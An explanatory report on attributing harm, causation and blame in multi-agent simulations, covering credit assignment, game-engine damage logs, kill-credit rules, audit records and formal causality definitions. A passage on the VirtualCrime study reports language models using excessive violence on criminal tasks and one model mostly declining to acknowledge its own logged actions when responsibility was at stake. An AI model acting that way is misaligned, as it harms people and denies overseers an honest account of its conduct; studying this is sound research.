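# Assigning harm and responsibility to agents in multi-agent simulations

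## What does it mean to assign harm to an agent?

A multi-agent simulation is a computer program in which several agents act in a shared artificial world. The agents may be characters in a combat game, cars on a simulated road, or language models (programs that generate text) playing the residents of a town. In many of these worlds, agents can hurt, kill or heal one another. Assigning harm means identifying which agent caused it and how responsible that agent is. *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, 2023) gives three reasons to assign responsibility when a multi-agent system fails: to hold agents accountable, to explain the failure, and to avoid future ones. Researchers who train agents also want to turn these assignments into rewards.

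The facts of a simulated death are unusually easy to establish because the simulator computes every blow. But two people who agree on every blow can still disagree about how much of the death to assign to each attacker.

### The simulated world

The environment is the world outside the agents, together with its rules. Its state at any moment is a full description of everything the rules depend on, such as where everyone stands, how much health everyone has left, and which doors are open. Each agent receives an observation, which often covers only part of the state, and then chooses an action. Given the current state and all the agents' actions, the rules assign a probability to each possible next state. The simulator draws the next state according to these probabilities, so the same sword stroke can hit in one run and miss in another.

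An agent's policy is its rule, which may involve chance, for choosing actions from what it has observed so far. An episode is one complete run from the starting state to the end. Researchers call the whole arrangement a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) uses this setting to study who caused what.

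Most of these environments also have a reward, a number that an agent receives after acting. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase the expected return, which is the sum of rewards. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Rewards have no moral content. The learning procedure works the same way whether a designer gives an agent ten points for a killing or takes ten away.

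### Three strikes and one death

The rest of this report uses one example. A victim has 100 health points. Agent C strikes first for 30 points, leaving 70. Agent A strikes next for 60, leaving 10. Agent B strikes last, also for 60, and kills the victim.

Each of the three could have refrained from striking, and no strike depended on another. A would have struck whether or not C had, and B would have struck whatever the other two did. This independence avoids a complication in a story that Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic discuss, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into a victim's coffee and an assassin adds poison only if the antidote is already there. Without the antidote, there would be no poison, so anyone who wants to know what the bodyguard's action achieved must first decide whether to let the assassin react to the change.

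Even so, plausible rules for assigning this death disagree with one another.

### Which action, and whose?

Reinforcement learning researchers studied a version of this problem long before anyone wanted to use simulations to judge responsibility. They call it credit assignment, which means working out how much each action or agent contributed to an outcome.

Assigning credit for an outcome is difficult even with a single agent. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) illustrates this with a toy environment in which an agent makes a series of two-way choices and earns a reward of 1 if it ends up on a particular square. Only the first choice determines whether it gets there, so a learner that credited its most recent choice would learn the wrong lesson. Real tasks add noise, which makes it hard to tell a good decision from good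 luck. Pignatelli and colleagues treat credit as the influence of an action on an outcome, which the learner has to estimate from limited experience. They acknowledge that the field has no settled mathematical definition of credit.

When there are several agents, we also don't know whose action mattered. Suppose a designer wants the victim alive, so C, A and B each get the same shared reward of −1 when it dies. The −1 could be due entirely to B, equally to all three, or half to A and half to B. The reward fits all of these equally well because it only fixes the sum of the three shares. *COSAC* (2026) starts from this problem. It is a method for training teams that act in a fixed order and share one reward, including teams of language models in which each model passes its work to the next.

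An agent that does nothing still collects the team's reward whenever its partners succeed, so training may give it little reason to act. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls this the lazy agent problem and adds that partial observation makes it worse, because an agent that cannot see its partners cannot easily tell their effect on the reward from its own.

### Four questions inside "who killed the victim?"

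The everyday question combines four separate questions, and much confusion comes from answering one of them and reporting the result as an answer to another.

*Who set off the event?* The instigator of a harmful or healing event is the agent whose action set it off, not the arrow, grenade or car that delivered it. An event record, the simulator's log entry for one change in an agent's health, may include the instigator. In the running example, C clearly set off the loss of 30 points, A the first loss of 60, and B the strike that killed.

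*Did the action cause the outcome?* Here the outcome is the death, not the loss of 60 points. To answer, we need to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The simplest way is the but-for test, which counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that causation in this sense is all-or-nothing, and that the answer always depends on the model. If a model of a patient's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, smoking cannot be a cause in that model, even if the patient smoked heavily.

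People who agree on the model can still disagree about who is responsible. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) imagine two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment, without knowing about each other. The laws of physics determine whose bullet arrives first. By their reading, the definition of cause that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl identifies only the assassin with the faster bullet as a cause. Baier and colleagues think that law and morality would hold both responsible, as their own account does.

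An agent's responsibility for an outcome can be a matter of degree. In Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election 11–0, and under his definition every voter is a cause of the victory. Yet each seems less responsible than a winning voter in a 6–5 election. Halpern and Hana Chockler proposed a measure that captures this difference by counting how many other votes would have to change before a given vote became decisive. In the 6–5 election, no other votes would have to change, so each winning voter has responsibility 1. In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

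These degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1. In the 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has responsibility 1, which makes six in total. Other methods, such as the Shapley value, divide a fixed total among the agents. The Shapley value gives each agent the average of what it adds to the group over all possible orders of joining. People's ordinary judgements do not reliably follow either pattern. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, report that people sometimes hold a member of a group responsible even when that member's contribution made no relevant difference to the outcome.

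Halpern uses the example of a firing squad to distinguish blame from causation and responsibility. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets, and no marksman knows which. The man with the live bullets is the only cause of the death and has responsibility 1, while the other nine have responsibility 0. Halpern defines blame as the responsibility an agent should expect to bear given what it knows, so each of the ten has blame 1/10. A perfect log of the shooting would let a reader identify who caused the death, but not distinguish the marksmen by blame.

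Ignorance can fully excuse an agent that causes harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion with no reason to expect one. That person caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. The entry also notes that moral responsibility requires certain powers and capacities, which people generally take young children and animals to lack. Formal work on attribution mostly avoids the large question of whether simulated agents have them, and Baier and colleagues deliberately avoid the word "blameworthiness". We cannot tell who deserves blame among C, A and B, because the set-up gives their damage figures but not what any of them knew or wanted.

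### Judging an episode and judging a policy

An agent can be responsible for something that happened or for something its policy makes likely. Triantafyllou explains the difference with traffic lights. Each agent controls the lights at one junction, and the system fails when some driver waits too long. To assign backward-looking responsibility for one such failure, we check whether the agent at that junction made a mistake or whether earlier mistakes at other junctions had already made the delay unavoidable. Forward-looking responsibility concerns how much extra waiting to expect from each agent's policy, over all the traffic that might turn up.

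The harm an agent does in one episode can differ greatly from the harm its policy does on average. Suppose that A's policy is to strike in one episode out of ten and B's is to strike in nine out of ten. In the episode where the victim died, both struck for 60 points each. On average, A's policy does 6 points of damage per episode and B's does 54. These averages should matter to someone deciding which agent to retrain, but they have no obvious use in judging this particular death.

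Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, put the forward-looking version into a formula. Let J(π) be the expected discounted return when the agents follow the joint policy π. If π* is the best joint policy available and πᵇ is the one the agents actually follow, the team's inefficiency is

Δ = J(π*) − J(πᵇ),

and the task is to give each agent a score that reflects its contribution to Δ. They call these scores "blame", although nothing in the formula refers to knowledge or intent. It is blame in the sense of a share of a shortfall.

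Groups complicate both perspectives. Baier and colleagues call a group forward responsible for an outcome if its members have a joint strategy that rules the outcome out in every possible play, and no smaller group within it has one. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and the bad outcome is a mismatch. Neither player alone can guarantee a match, but the pair can by agreeing on heads. If they play and one chooses heads and the other tails, then looking back, each player caused the mismatch, since a different choice by either would have prevented it. Baier and colleagues call this causal responsibility. Neither player has strategic responsibility, which requires that the player could have been sure of preventing the outcome given what it knew at the time.

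Papers use these labels differently. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) call their notion of responsibility backward, but they compute it from the probability of an outcome under given strategies, over every run those strategies could produce. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. One car fails to stop with probability 0.2 if it brakes, and the other with probability 0.6. If neither brakes, they crash for certain. If both brake, they still crash with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. So when neither brakes, only 0.88 of the crash probability can be assigned, because no choice by the two cars could have removed the remaining 0.12. In the running example, the remainder is zero because nobody would have died if all three agents had refrained.

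### A useful signal and a fair verdict

A training method needs attributions that make the agents better. *COSAC* compares what an agent did with alternatives it might have done and counts the effect on downstream agents. It uses no critic (a separate model that estimates future returns) and makes no extra calls to the reward function. The resulting signal is informative and takes little compute. It can be too harsh on an agent in one episode and too lenient in the next without hurting training much, provided the errors cancel over thousands of episodes.

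A verdict that blames an agent too little for one death does not make up for one that blames it too much for another. In their 2021 paper, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic say they aim to evaluate contributions fairly and interpretably, not to help agents learn, and some of the properties they want would look odd as requirements for a training signal. One is Blackstone consistency, which requires that an agent never receive more blame merely because the judge is unsure what policies the agents follow. It is named after the jurist who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. The simplest way to meet this requirement is to give every agent a score of zero, which satisfies nearly all the properties on their list but explains none of the harm.

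The two purposes overlap because agents can respond to verdicts. Mu and Najib study agents that weigh their reward against the responsibility they would incur, so the rule for attributing responsibility is itself an incentive. Performance monotonicity, another property from the 2021 paper, guards against a perverse incentive. An agent should not receive more blame for switching to a policy with an equal or higher expected return when the other agents' policies are fixed.

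Philosophers have debated a similar tension in how people blame each other. Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart held that the point of blame is its effect on future conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such views "forward-looking" because of the reason they give for blaming anyone at all, whereas Triantafyllou's use of the word concerns whether the object of judgement is a policy or an episode. The strongest criticism of some of these views is that they could, in exceptional cases, justify treating a person as blameworthy who is known to be innocent. In a simulator, doing this is an ordinary design choice. Suppose the running example also had a medic, too far away to reach the victim in time. Charging the medic for the death might well teach medics to stay closer to the fighting, and fewer victims might die in later episodes, but the charge would be false as a finding about this episode.

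## How does a simulator record who hurt, killed or healed whom?

Any charge against C, A, B or the medic has to start from what the simulator recorded when the victim's health changed. Video-game developers routinely have to keep track of who harmed whom, because players want to know who got the kill. Many simulated worlds also run on game engines, general-purpose programs that handle movement, collisions and damage. One of the best known is Unreal, made by Epic Games.

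### From a blow to a log entry

To damage something in Unreal, code calls the victim's TakeDamage function. According to *Damage in UE4* (Farris, 2014), the call passes the amount of damage, a description of the event, the instigator and the damage causer. The instigator is typically a controller, the part of the program through which a human player or an AI routine directs a character. The damage causer is the thing that did the damage. When a character walks through a campfire, the fire is the damage causer and the instigator is whoever lit it.

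Suppose A's strike in the running example is an arrow. When it hits the victim, the collision triggers a call to TakeDamage with 60 as the amount, A's controller as the instigator and the arrow as the damage causer. The event description contains the direction of the hit and details of the spot it struck. For an explosion, it would contain the centre of the blast and the way damage falls off with distance. The victim's own code determines the effect of the damage. Here it subtracts 60 from the victim's health and checks whether any is left.

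The game handles that last step. Farris explains that Unreal doesn't define "hit points" or "death", because these vary so much between games that attempts to generalise them had caused more trouble than they prevented. The engine therefore passes on the damage and the identity of whoever caused it, but each designer has to write the rule for who killed whom.

If a victim falls off a cliff, the ground does the damage, so there is no attacker to record. The documentation for Unreal Engine describes a fallback for damage that the world causes. If the damage call contains no controller, or only the victim's own, the engine records the last controller that hit the victim. If A knocks someone over the edge, the engine therefore attributes the fall to A, which seems right. But it also attributes the fall to A if A grazes the victim and the victim carelessly walks over the edge a minute later, unless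 the game has cleared the entry in the meantime. The fallback is a guess about causation, but the log records it in the same way as an observed fact.

### Healing leaves the same trace

Fortnite, Epic Games' online shooter, lets outside designers program their own game worlds. Epic's *damage args* describes an act of damage by its instigator, source (such as a player, weapon or vehicle) and amount. *Healing args* has the same three fields for healing, and *healing result*, which reports a completed act of healing, adds the target. The log therefore records a medic who restores 40 points with a bandage much as it records A with the arrow. Epic uses a single type of instigator for both harm and healing, and notes that programs often use it to calculate players' damage scores.

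Space Station 14, another multiplayer simulation, uses one kind of event for both damage and healing. Each event has a yes-or-no field for whether any part of the change was damage. A treatment that closed a deep wound but caused a small burn would have the same value in that field as an attack, so a reader also needs the amounts to tell them apart. But if code sets the victim's damage directly to some number, the field for the size of the change is empty.

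Even a correct damage figure may differ from the health the victim lost. Epic Games explains that in Fortnite, a shield can take damage while health stays the same. Warcraft Logs, a service for analysing fights in the online game World of Warcraft, keeps separate figures for damage done, damage absorbed by shields, damage before reductions, and "overkill", which is damage beyond the health the victim had left. In the running example, B dealt 60 points of damage to a victim with 10 health left, so 50 points were overkill.

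### Who gets the kill?

The simplest form of kill credit gives the whole kill to the agent that lands the final blow. Two other rules divide credit for the death in proportion to damage, but they differ in what they count.

| Agent | Last hit | Raw damage | Health actually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0% | 30 of 150 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| A | 0% | 60 of 150 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| B | 100% | 60 of 150 (40%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

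B is the sole killer under one rule and the smallest contributor under another, though both rules use the same three log entries. Counting only the health removed ignores damage beyond the victim's remaining health, but it makes each agent's share depend heavily on the order of the strikes. If A and B had swapped places, they would have swapped shares too, although each would have struck just as hard. If C had gone last, the victim would already have been dead and C's share would have been zero.

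Last-hit credit is popular partly because the game can look up the instigator of the final event without storing earlier hits. In *[Multiplayer] Programming Player Assists logic, need help!*, a thread on an Unreal developer forum, one developer reports that counting kills this way was easy but doesn't know how to count assists, the lesser credits for players who damaged the victim earlier. Another suggests keeping a list of everyone who has hit each character and removing a name when a timer runs out. When the character dies, everyone still on the list gets an assist. A third suggests storing a full history of hits, then deleting the old ones, clearing the list when health regenerates, or keeping only the most recent or most damaging hits.

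These choices change who gets credit. Suppose C strikes the victim at 0 seconds, A strikes at 8, and B lands the killing blow at 12. If hits expire after 10 seconds, A gets an assist and C gets nothing. If they expire after 15, both get one. Now suppose a medic restores 5 points just before B's strike, and the game clears the list of attackers whenever anyone heals the victim. Only B is then on the list, although 85 points of the earlier damage remain unhealed.

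Players resent it when last-hit credit goes to someone other than the player who did most of the work to defeat an enemy, and they call this kill stealing. A might well accuse B of it here, and B could reply that the victim still had 10 points left and might have got away. Damage totals can't settle the argument, because they don't show what would have happened if B had held back. To find that out, we would need to replay the episode with B's action changed.

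Some games avoid the dispute over credit by dividing the reward in proportion to damage. Battlefield 4 instead records a kill for a player who did enough damage, even when a teammate lands the final blow. If A's 60 points were enough, A and B would each have a kill, though only one agent had died. That is harmless on a scoreboard, but anyone who counted deaths by adding up kills would get too high a number. The choice of rule also matters more when a learning agent is rewarded for its kills.

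### How names go missing

All of these rules assume that the log contains the right names. Developers and players have documented several ways in which it doesn't.

Bohemia Interactive's *lastEntityCausingDamage only stores damage instigator* reports that a kill record in Arma, a series of military simulation games, can include the soldier but omit the vehicle involved. In the test it describes, a player shoots a tank and waits for it to explode. The damage entries before the explosion list a vehicle as the source and the soldier as the instigator. The kill entry lists the soldier as the source and leaves the instigator field empty, so it doesn't show that a vehicle was involved. Bohemia's tracker lists the report as open.

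A fault in Lyra, a sample game for Unreal, left the attacker out of the record of damage. Unreal Engine (2023) traces the fault to a change in how the game applied damage. The new code altered health indirectly and did not pass on who had started the change. When a bot shot a player, the health event still fired, but a test that printed the instigator gave "None". The victim lost health as usual, so a designer who watched only the health bars could easily have missed the fault. The developers received the report in March 2023 and resolved it in June.

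A wrong name in the instigator field is harder to notice than an empty field. In *Damaged Events are Bugged and will give Incorrect Instigators*, a Fortnite designer reports that damage from code with no instigator still arrives with a character in that field, although the documentation says the field can be empty in such cases. A user in *Does the damage_result instigator or source even work??* reports the same for damage from the storm that closes in on Fortnite's players. These are unconfirmed user reports, but if they are right, a tally of attacks would include some that no agent made, and a reader could not identify them from the log alone.

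### Fixed rules and written stories

Simulated societies of language models also need a way to decide who has hurt whom. Some use arithmetic, as games do. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, built a band of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in which each agent has health points (HP) and dies when they run out. Starting a fight costs the attacker 1 HP. If the attack succeeds, the target loses HP equal to the attacker's physical ability, rounded down. If it fails, the target loses nothing. The probability of success is

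P = min(max(0.5 + I + 0.4 tanh(Δ/S), 0.1), 0.9),

where Δ is the attacker's physical ability minus the target's, and I and S are adjustable constants. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. With I at zero, two evenly matched agents each have a 50% chance of landing an attack, and no mismatch can push the chance below 10% or above 90%.

Robbery also uses up 1 of the robber's HP and has the same chance of success, but the robber chooses an amount of HP and takes it from the victim if the robbery succeeds. Agents can also give HP away, which always succeeds. These transfers make the source of a change explicit, because one agent's loss is another's gain. The amounts can differ, though, because no agent can exceed its maximum HP. If an agent gives 20 HP to a companion who is 5 below the maximum, the giver loses 20 and the companion gains only 5. A log that recorded only the companion's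 gain would understate the giver's loss.

HP also drains over time, which is a problem for last-hit credit. If a robber takes 9 of a victim's 10 HP and the ordinary drain removes the last point a step later, the final event has no instigator, so a last-hit rule would credit nobody with the kill. Unreal's fallback would credit the robber. That seems closer to the truth, although the fallback gave a worse answer for the careless victim on the cliff.

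Zhou and colleagues use a last-hit rule for hunting. The hunter whose blow kills the animal gains HP equal to the animal's maximum health, and hunters who only wounded it gain nothing from their hits. If the victim in the running example were an animal and C, A and B were hunters, each would lose 1 HP for attacking. B would then gain up to 100 HP, and A and C would get some only if B chose to share.

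The agents in this society also use the record. Each agent sees its interactions from the last 15 steps, and its memory has slots for what it did to every other agent and what that agent did to it. If the log records the wrong instigator, the victim could therefore take revenge on an agent that had never harmed it.

Other simulations use written descriptions instead of arithmetic. *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives language models criminal tasks, such as robbery and kidnapping, in a text-based world. On each turn, a model called the Attacker proposes an action. A second model, the Judge, lists one to four possible outcomes with their probabilities, and the program draws one. A third model, the World Manager, writes what happened.

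The World Manager's account of the direct effects includes a casualty assessment, which consists of a type (no harm, damage to a facility, personal injury or personal death) and a free-text description. There is no separate field for the victim, the attacker or the severity of the injury. A description such as "two guards hurt in the struggle" doesn't show whether one member of the Attacker's team hurt both guards or each had a different assailant. The Attacker's proposal specifies who carries out the action, and sometimes a target, so a reader can often fill in the missing details by matching the two entries. That works less well for harm that guards or bystanders do in response, because the World Manager writes their reactions in a later step whose format has no casualty assessment.

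Two human annotators read 25 runs and rated the World Manager's updates 4.57 out of 5 on average. This suggests that the stories are coherent, but a coherent story can still leave unclear who hurt whom.

Tang and colleagues avoid the problem in their main measure of excessive violence. A keyword program checks only the Attacker's text for more force or destruction than the task required. An attempted killing counts as lethal force whether or not anyone dies. By this measure, the models used excessive violence in 133 of 960 runs (13.9%). That figure is useful evidence of what the models tried to do, but it does not count casualties. Anyone comparing it with the number of assaults in a simulated society such as Emergence World would have to check whether that number counts attempts or injuries.

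Questioning the agents afterwards is a poor substitute for a good record. Tang and colleagues showed each model the log of its own run and asked whether it had produced three of the logged actions. Six of the eight models acknowledged all three in at least 88% of runs, however the researchers framed the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 87.5% of runs under neutral framing, but in only 6.2% when told that the events had been real and that responsibility was at stake, mostly because it refused to answer.

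### Who gave the order?

A log can list the right instigator for every blow but omit the agent that ordered it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in systems of language-model agents that delegate work. One agent hands a task to a second, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log contains the second agent's call, but not that the first agent started the task or that the second chose the add-on during the run. An investigator would find the agent that made the call and might well stop there.

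For each action, Nian and colleagues define a responsibility chain that runs from the immediate executor back to whoever started the process. Let d be the true length of the chain and r the length that an investigator can recover, counting from the executor and stopping at the first gap. They then define two measures over all the relevant actions:

- Attribution completeness is the fraction of actions for which r = d.
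- Attribution chain depth is the average value of r.

We can extend the running example with a commander, D, who orders B to strike, while C and A act on their own initiative. The true chain has length 1 for C and A, and 2 for B. If the log lists only the strikers, r is 1 in every case, so completeness is 2/3 and depth is 1. If it also includes D's order, completeness rises to 1 and depth to 4/3.

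Neither depth nor completeness is enough alone. A depth of 1 would be perfect if no agent took orders. Completeness is all-or-nothing for each action, so missing the last link of a five-link chain lowers the score as much as missing four links. Both measures also assume that responsibility passes along a single chain. When several agents influence one another, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with part of a network, in which a link from one agent to another means that the first agent's output influenced the second's action. They don't give a formula for scoring how much of such a network an investigator has recovered.

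Recording more doesn't have to be slow. A tool by some of the same researchers checks each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The tool records the immediate executor but only part of the chain above it. Nian and colleagues also say they have not yet fully audited any deployed system, from record to verdict.

### A record that can answer later questions

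Nian and colleagues prove that if deciding whether someone broke a machine-checkable rule requires a certain field, and none of the relevant entries contains it, no amount of other data can settle the question. The same is true of questions about harm, so a designer has to choose the fields before the run starts. The table gives a format that would record the data needed to answer the questions in the rest of this report, with the entry for B's strike filled in.

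| Field | Entry for B's strike | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Event number | 3 | Which action came first, when two have the same time? |
| Time | 12 seconds | Did one cause act before another could? |
| Victim | V | Who was harmed, and was it an opponent, a teammate or a bystander? |
| Health change | 60 attempted, 10 removed (from 10 to 0) | How bad was the harm, and did later healing undo it? |
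| Object | B's sword | Did a weapon, vehicle or tool deliver the harm? |
| Instigator | B | Whose action should a replay change, and who might bear a share of responsibility? |
| Parent event | None (or the number of D's order) | Did another agent's action lead to this one? |
| Available alternatives | Strike, wait, retreat | What could B have done instead? |
| Random seed | 4127 | Would the victim have died if B had acted differently and luck had stayed the same? |

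The record of a health change needs both the attempted damage and the health removed, because the two gave very different shares for A and B. Logging the death as a separate event, with B's strike as its parent, is also safer, because anyone analyzing the log can then choose whether to credit the last hit.

When an agent acts, the simulator should store the other actions available to it, since these depend on the state of the world at that moment. In the hunter-gatherer simulation, for example, a robber cannot demand more HP than the victim has. An investigator who reconstructed the options later might fault an agent for not taking one it never had.

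For judgements of blame, the record must also make it possible to recover what each agent knew. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a record of harm should cover each party's causal contribution and the information available to it, including information it could reasonably have been expected to have. They include the latter so that nobody can escape responsibility by keeping poor documentation. In a conventional simulator, rerunning the episode from its seed can regenerate every observation, so the log may not need to store them all. Language-model agents are less predictable. Tang and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness in the Judge and the World Manager to make their results easier to reproduce, but left the Attacker at its default setting. The log should therefore keep the full text that each language-model agent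 received and wrote.

Replaying an episode without one agent's action can also change the random draws that other agents receive. Suppose that every strike uses one draw to decide whether it hits, and that all the draws come from a single sequence, generated from a number called the seed. If an investigator replays the episode without C's strike, A's strike receives the draw that C's had used, and B's receives the draw that A's had used. A draw that produced a hit for one attacker may produce a miss for a less accurate one, so A or B might now miss. The victim would then survive because the draws were reassigned, even though two hits of 60 would have killed it without C's help. Giving each agent its own seed, or each event its own draw, prevents this.

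## When is an agent's action a cause of a death?

The most direct way to find out whether a strike caused the death is the but-for test, in which we remove the strike and check whether the victim still dies. The three strikes in the running example total 150 points against a victim with 100, so we can apply the test by subtraction.

| Strike removed | Total damage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | Victim dies |
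| C's | 120 | Victim dies |
| A's | 90 | Victim survives with 10 points |
| B's | 90 | Victim survives with 10 points |

By this test A and B each caused the death, and C did not. C's strike took 30 points from the victim, so C caused an injury, but without it the victim would still have died from the same strike by B. Whatever C does, the victim dies if A and B both strike and survives otherwise. None of the usual rules for kill credit produces this result. A last-hit rule leaves out A, and both ways of dividing credit by damage give C a share.

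Removing an action doesn't specify what the agent does instead. In formal versions of the test, it is enough that some available alternative would have prevented the outcome. Suppose C could have dragged the victim to safety. C's strike is then a cause of the death, even though the victim would still have died if C had merely waited. An investigator who wants to compare each strike only with waiting has to say so, and the same choice also arises in defining harm. For now, we assume that waiting is the only alternative to striking.

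### Two deaths that defeat the test

In a version with heavier blows, A and B each hit the victim for 100 points at the same moment. Either blow alone would have killed the victim, so removing one does not prevent the death. Neither blow passes the but-for test, although the victim is plainly dead because of them. This is called overdetermination, which means that several actions were each enough for the outcome.

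Suppose instead that A's 100-point blow kills the victim a second before B's lands. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome before a backup cause can. Again, neither attacker counts as a cause under the but-for test, since B's blow would have killed the victim if A's had not. But here it seems obvious that only A killed the victim.

In both stories, the victim survives if we remove both blows, so testing pairs of actions would identify the killers. But it would also wrongly identify B, along with A, in the second story. A better test has to consider whether B's blow landed on a living victim, since this is how the two stories differ.

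### Writing the fight as equations

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers such a test. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that fixes each variable from its causes and from noise. The noise variables get their values from outside the model. Once we know all of them, the equations determine everything else. In the running example, let A, B and C equal 1 if that agent strikes and 0 if it does not, and let D equal 1 if the victim dies. The equation for the death is

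D = 1 if 30C + 60A + 60B ≥ 100, and D = 0 otherwise.

These equations run only from causes to effects. To find out what would have happened without A's strike, we replace the equation for A with A = 0, leave the noise and every other equation alone, and solve again. Researchers call this an intervention. If we set D to 0 instead, we learn nothing about whether A struck, because D is not one of A's causes.

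Let M be the model, u the actual values of the noise, and φ the outcome. X stands for one or more variables whose actual values were x. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- X = x and φ both happened.
- There is an alternative setting x′, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
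- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The formula means that if we change X to x′ and hold W at its actual values, φ does not happen. When W is empty, this is the but-for test, so any single action that passes that test also counts as a cause here. The last condition removes irrelevant extras. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

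Holding variables at their actual values solves the preemption case if the model contains the right variables. Let LA equal 1 if A's blow lands on a living victim, and define LB the same way for B. The equations are LA = A, LB = 1 if B = 1 and LA = 0, and D = 1 if either blow lands. In the episode, LB was 0 because the victim was already dead. If we hold LB at 0 and remove A's blow, the victim survives, so A's blow is a cause. B's blow is not a cause, because removing it never saves the victim. A's blow still lands, whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

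If we leave out LA and LB, the model becomes "the victim dies if A or B strikes", which is also the model of two simultaneous blows. The definition then gives the same result for both deaths, so an investigator needs the times in the event record as well as the agents' names.

When A and B strike at the same time, we would have to change both actions to save the victim, so the modified definition treats the two blows together as the cause and each blow as part of it. Two older versions made each blow a cause by itself, because they let an investigator set other variables to values they never had, such as B holding back. This caused problems in other cases. In one of Halpern's examples, one person loads a second person's gun, the second never fires, and a third shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. The modified version does not count the loading as a cause of the death, but the original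 did, because the loading would have mattered if the second person had fired and the third had not.

Whether a blow counts as a cause still depends on how finely the model describes the death. Suppose we add variables for "killed by A alone", "killed by B alone" and "killed by both". If we hold the first two at their actual value of 0 and remove A's blow, the victim survives. The same holds for B's blow, so each blow becomes a full cause, though nothing about the fight has changed. Halpern defends this result, arguing that someone who includes such variables cares how the death came about. He also says he knows of no convincing argument that any definition of causation is the right one, and he judges definitions by whether they are useful.

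### Working backwards from the death

*Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) builds on a definition that identifies causes without removing any actions. It starts with the action that turned the effect from false to true, provided nothing later reversed it, and then adds earlier actions that made that one possible or effective.

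In the running example, B's strike turned "dead" from false to true. This was possible only because the victim had 60 points or fewer left, and A's strike had caused that by taking the victim from 70 to 10. A's 60-point strike would have left the victim with 60 or fewer even from full health, so the chain stops at A and excludes C. The chain therefore starts with B, the agent a last-hit rule would credit, but also includes A. The definition also handles preemption, because hitting a victim who is already dead doesn't turn "dead" from false to true.

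Causes are harder to identify when agents move simultaneously, because the whole round of moves changes the world at once. Karimian and colleagues look for the smallest sets of moves that are enough to bring about the effect, and allow more than one. If two 100-point blows land together, for example, each is enough alone, so each is its own set.

They also hold that doing nothing is never an actual cause. On their view, a medic who could have saved the victim but stayed put did not cause the death, though the medic might bear what they call strategic responsibility, which concerns the choices an agent had. In Halpern's equations, staying put is another value of the medic's variable, and it passes the but-for test if going to help would have saved the victim. Anyone who wants to hold agents responsible for neglect has to decide whether inaction can be a cause before choosing a definition.

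### Replaying an episode

Subtraction works for C, A and B because none of them reacts to the others. Suppose instead that B strikes only when the victim has fewer than 20 points left. Without C's strike, A's strike leaves the victim with 40 points, B never strikes, and the victim survives. C's strike is now a but-for cause of the death, though the log shows the same three strikes.

The same thing happens with helpful actions. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) describes a car with a distracted driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant that brakes when the detector sends it a signal. The detector and the assistant are both but-for causes of the car avoiding a collision. If we switch off the detector, the assistant gets no signal and drives on.

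To find such effects, we have to run the episode again and let the agents respond. Triantafyllou and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on actual causality, show how to do this for the decentralised decision processes in which researchers model multi-agent worlds. The probabilities in such a process are enough to predict how often the victim would survive if A held back, but not whether this victim would have. They therefore rewrite every random step as a fixed function with a separate noise term. For the state s, the joint action a and the noise u,

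sₜ = g(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, uₜ).

Similar equations describe what each agent observes, its information state (everything it uses to decide), and the action it chooses. The noise terms now contain all the randomness in the episode, so each setting of them produces exactly one episode.

A counterfactual replay replaces the equation for one agent's action at one moment with the alternative action, then solves all the equations again with the same noise as in the original episode. Other agents keep the same policies and random draws, but may act differently because they observe different things. In the variant where B waits for a weakened victim, B would hold back in this replay.

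### The assassin and the bodyguard

When agents react, both the but-for test and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition can give odd answers. In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and its policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies.

If we prevent the first poisoning, the assassin uses its second chance, so we have to change both actions to save the victim. The but-for cause is therefore the pair of poisoning the water at the first chance and *not* poisoning it at the second. This is a strange result, because it lists leaving the water alone among the causes of a poisoning.

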